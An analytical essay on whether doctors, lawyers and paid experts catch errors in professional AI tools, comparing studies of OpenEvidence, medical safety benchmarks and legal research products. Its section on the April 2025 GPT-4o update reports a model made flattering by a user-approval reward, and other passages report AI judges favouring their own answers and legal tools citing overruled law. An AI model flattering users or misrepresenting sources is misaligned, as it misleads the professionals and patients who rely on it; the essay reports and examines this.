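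Most doctors whom NBC interviewed said they clicked on the sources only when an answer surprised them, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. A wrong answer that matched the doctor's expectation would go unchecked. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 100 answers to real clinical dilemmas, some of them from OpenEvidence, and their satisfaction didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature. If that holds generally, a developer who tracks only satisfaction can't tell when the citations get worse.

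OpenEvidence is free to verified US physicians and earns money from advertisements, many of them for drugs. Sacra estimates OpenEvidence's annualised revenue at $300 million in July 2026, double the figure at the end of 2025. Advertisers pay for doctors' attention, so an error costs OpenEvidence money only if it drives doctors away.

### Two studies with opposite winners

In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in Nature Medicine of OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models. It had three parts: 500 exam-style questions from the MedQA benchmark, 500 tasks from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to their hospital's own version of ChatGPT. Language models graded the HealthBench answers. For the doctors' questions, three physicians from a panel of twelve graded each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing its source.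 Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise, gives the scores:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the doctors' questions, Google's free search summaries scored 3.27, about the same as the two medical products. The physicians saw no significant difference in safety between the systems. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of these questions, and the general models declined 1 to 3%.

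OpenEvidence called for the NYU team's study to be retracted. It argued that general models had already seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions with their answers, and that HealthBench rewards style. *Benchmark bickering* (Kucharski) quotes an example in which OpenEvidence's answer lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence also accused the NYU team of a conflict of interest, saying the team had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power an in-house product and been refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, said the team had disclosed the relevant interests and stood by the results.

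The objection about leaked questions is fair, and the study's peer reviewers had raised a similar one. It doesn't apply to the doctors' questions, which weren't public, although OpenEvidence complained that outsiders couldn't see how the team had chosen them. The company also cites such tests when the results favour it. It announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam in 2025 and the first perfect score on MedQA in September 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

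OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper came out, according to Palmer, and their preprint appeared less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written which answer. OpenEvidence was compared with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

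Physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Gemini and Claude came out about even, and GPT-5.5 lost by 21.1 points. (GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, so length can't explain its lead over those two.)

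OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 of them, and 1.8% responded. Researchers with no ties to the company analysed the data without knowing which system was which. This limits how much the company could have influenced the result. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who had no account with it.

The physicians didn't agree closely with each other. Feng and colleagues count two ratings as agreeing if they are within one step on a five-point scale, which happened 74 to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random among the five options would agree 52% of the time. The physicians took a median of about two minutes to read two answers and make five judgements, which probably lowered their agreement.

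Each study took its questions from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product did better. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence set were far longer. Doctors may also have learned which tool is better for which questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who wasn't involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses on OpenEvidence and uses a general model for tricky cases.

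The grading must matter too, because both studies used HealthBench questions and still disagreed. When language models graded the answers, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model. Physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence's answers. Model versions had changed between the studies, but the result supports the complaint that AI graders favour answers like their own. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured answers like its own when Feng and colleagues used it as a judge.

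### Counting harmful errors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a third study, led from Stanford and Harvard, examined how often the advice could hurt someone. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases adapted from real requests for a specialist's opinion, judging how harmful it would be to take each wrong action or leave out each right one. The researchers then checked which actions each system recommended.

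According to Palmer's account of the July 2026 version, four medical chatbots made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6% for general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The strict automated grader often counted implied advice as missing, so the absolute error rates may be too high.

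This is the best evidence here that a product built for experts can be safer than a general one. It doesn't show that the customers caused the difference, because the medical chatbots also retrieve clinical texts before they answer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also found OpenEvidence ahead of nine other systems on realistic cases. But one of the nine was the medical model Baichuan-M4, which led only on standardised cases, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about medical products in general.

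NOHARM suggests another reason for the NYU result. The NYU team typed every question into OpenEvidence by hand, because the company gave them no automated access. Manual scores were always lower than automated ones where Wu and colleagues could compare the two for medical products, though they ran the two kinds of test at different times.

Doctors' choices didn't follow the safety scores closely. The study included a trial in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases, two of them with any resource they liked. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that they had chosen its product more often than all other outside chatbots combined. According to Palmer, nobody chose Doximity's, although Doximity boasted of ranking above OpenEvidence on the benchmark. The differences between the four medical chatbots were too small to be statistically significant, so doctors could hardly have noticed them and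 chosen a product accordingly.

Some errors, such as invented references, do seem to have disappeared. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as invented, but they didn't test whether the references supported the claims. The systematic review of eleven studies also found no invented citations but did find misinterpreted ones. Misread papers take much longer to discover than invented references, which are easy to spot and embarrassing for a company whose customers need to trust it. The dermatologists' experiment suggested that a plausible citation makes doctors less likely to resist a wrong answer.

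### Legal research tools

Lawyers have the same reasons to demand correct answers, and companies that sell to them have made strong claims about accuracy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieving real documents reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these products on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42% accurately. Those two and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool did so most often. Ask Practical Law AI gave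 incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but far more often than their advertising suggested.

In one example, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The case it relied on is real, so a wrong answer could still literally meet LexisNexis's promise about linked citations. The company defended itself by saying it had promised real citations, not perfection. Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used it. Outsiders can't check that figure, but it isn't absurd, because Magesh and colleagues designed some of their questions to expose weaknesses.

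Lawyers were already buying such tools, and at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms were using some form of AI by January 2024. Yet no vendor had published evidence for its claims, and Magesh and colleagues describe their study as the first preregistered test of these tools. Customers may have complained privately, but a lawyer can discover that a tool has misread a case only by reading the case, and avoiding that work is a big reason to buy the tool.

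These scores are old. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison on about 200 US legal research questions, in which lawyers scored 69% overall and four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT, one of the four, was about as accurate as the three specialist legal products, whose clearest advantage was again in citing suitable authorities. The comparison didn't include LexisNexis's or Westlaw's tools, and lawyers still have little public evidence for choosing between those two.

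### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put user approval ahead of expert doubts when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

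Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced judges of how models behave, not doctors or lawyers. OpenAI released the update on 25 April anyway and began to withdraw it three days later, after users had complained publicly.

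In one sense, customers got OpenAI to correct its model very quickly, but flattery is unusually easy to punish. Anyone could recognise it in a screenshot, it annoyed or alarmed people, and OpenAI could fix it by restoring the previous version. None of this is true of a wrong dose that only a cardiologist would notice.

The episode also shows another form of the dilution, in which a few testers' vague worry was weighed against measured approval from users. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give such worries more weight and could block a release because of them, even when the metrics looked good.

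### Paying experts directly

A developer that doesn't want to rely on customer complaints can hire experts, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT and GDPval. Mercor, whose business is recruiting professionals to help train and test models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total.

Paying experts avoids some of the problems with relying on expert customers. The developer knows who the experts are, so it can keep their judgements separate from everyone else's. It can also ask them directly whether an answer is correct, give them time to check, and have them look for rare errors that customers seldom report.

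By 2026, companies in medicine were using experts to check answers already in use as well as to compare models. In Doximity's PeerCheck, announced in December 2025, specialists review a sample of its chatbot's answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and bias. OpenEvidence paid the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study. In July 2026 it introduced EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade for the strength of its evidence. The tool has the same weakness as any automatic judge, and a doctor who sees a high grade may check even less.

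The developer still decides what the experts look at and whether anyone else sees the results. OpenEvidence had a strong interest in the outcome of the study it paid for. Doximity's reviewers may be finding many errors, but customers would need to see the error rates to compare Doximity with a rival.

### Who finds the errors

Daniel Nadler, who founded OpenEvidence, thinks doctors can judge for themselves how far to trust the product. He told Palmer that they begin by asking it questions they know the answers to. This is a sensible start, but it tests the chatbot on the questions where doctors need it least. A doctor who tries 20 familiar questions and finds no errors can't rule out an error rate of 10%, since a chatbot with that rate would answer all 20 correctly about 12% of the time.

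Demand from professionals has probably had some effect. Medical and legal products link to their sources, and doctors' concern about liability seems to be part of the reason for Doximity's reviews. General chatbots for the public have had less reason to offer source links or reviews. But nearly all the error rates in this section come from researchers, some of whom had to type in questions by hand because companies wouldn't give them access.

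This may understate what customers do, because companies don't publish the complaints they receive. Studies are also slow to come out. Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, calls the NYU study obsolete on arrival, since its last tests took place in February and it came out in June. A company that fixes a reported error within a week could improve its model a great deal between two papers.

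Publicity does seem to influence companies. Wu and colleagues struggled to get automated access to the best-known medical chatbots. After they published a preliminary version of their study with sample cases and code, the next version included OpenEvidence and three other companies. It did not include UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, which said that it evaluates such requests carefully.

Hospitals might be able to demand more than individual doctors can. OpenEvidence has begun signing contracts with them, and Doximity says 150 health systems use its AI tools. A hospital that buys for thousands of doctors could make independent testing a condition of the contract and compare products on its own cases, where it knows what happened to the patients.
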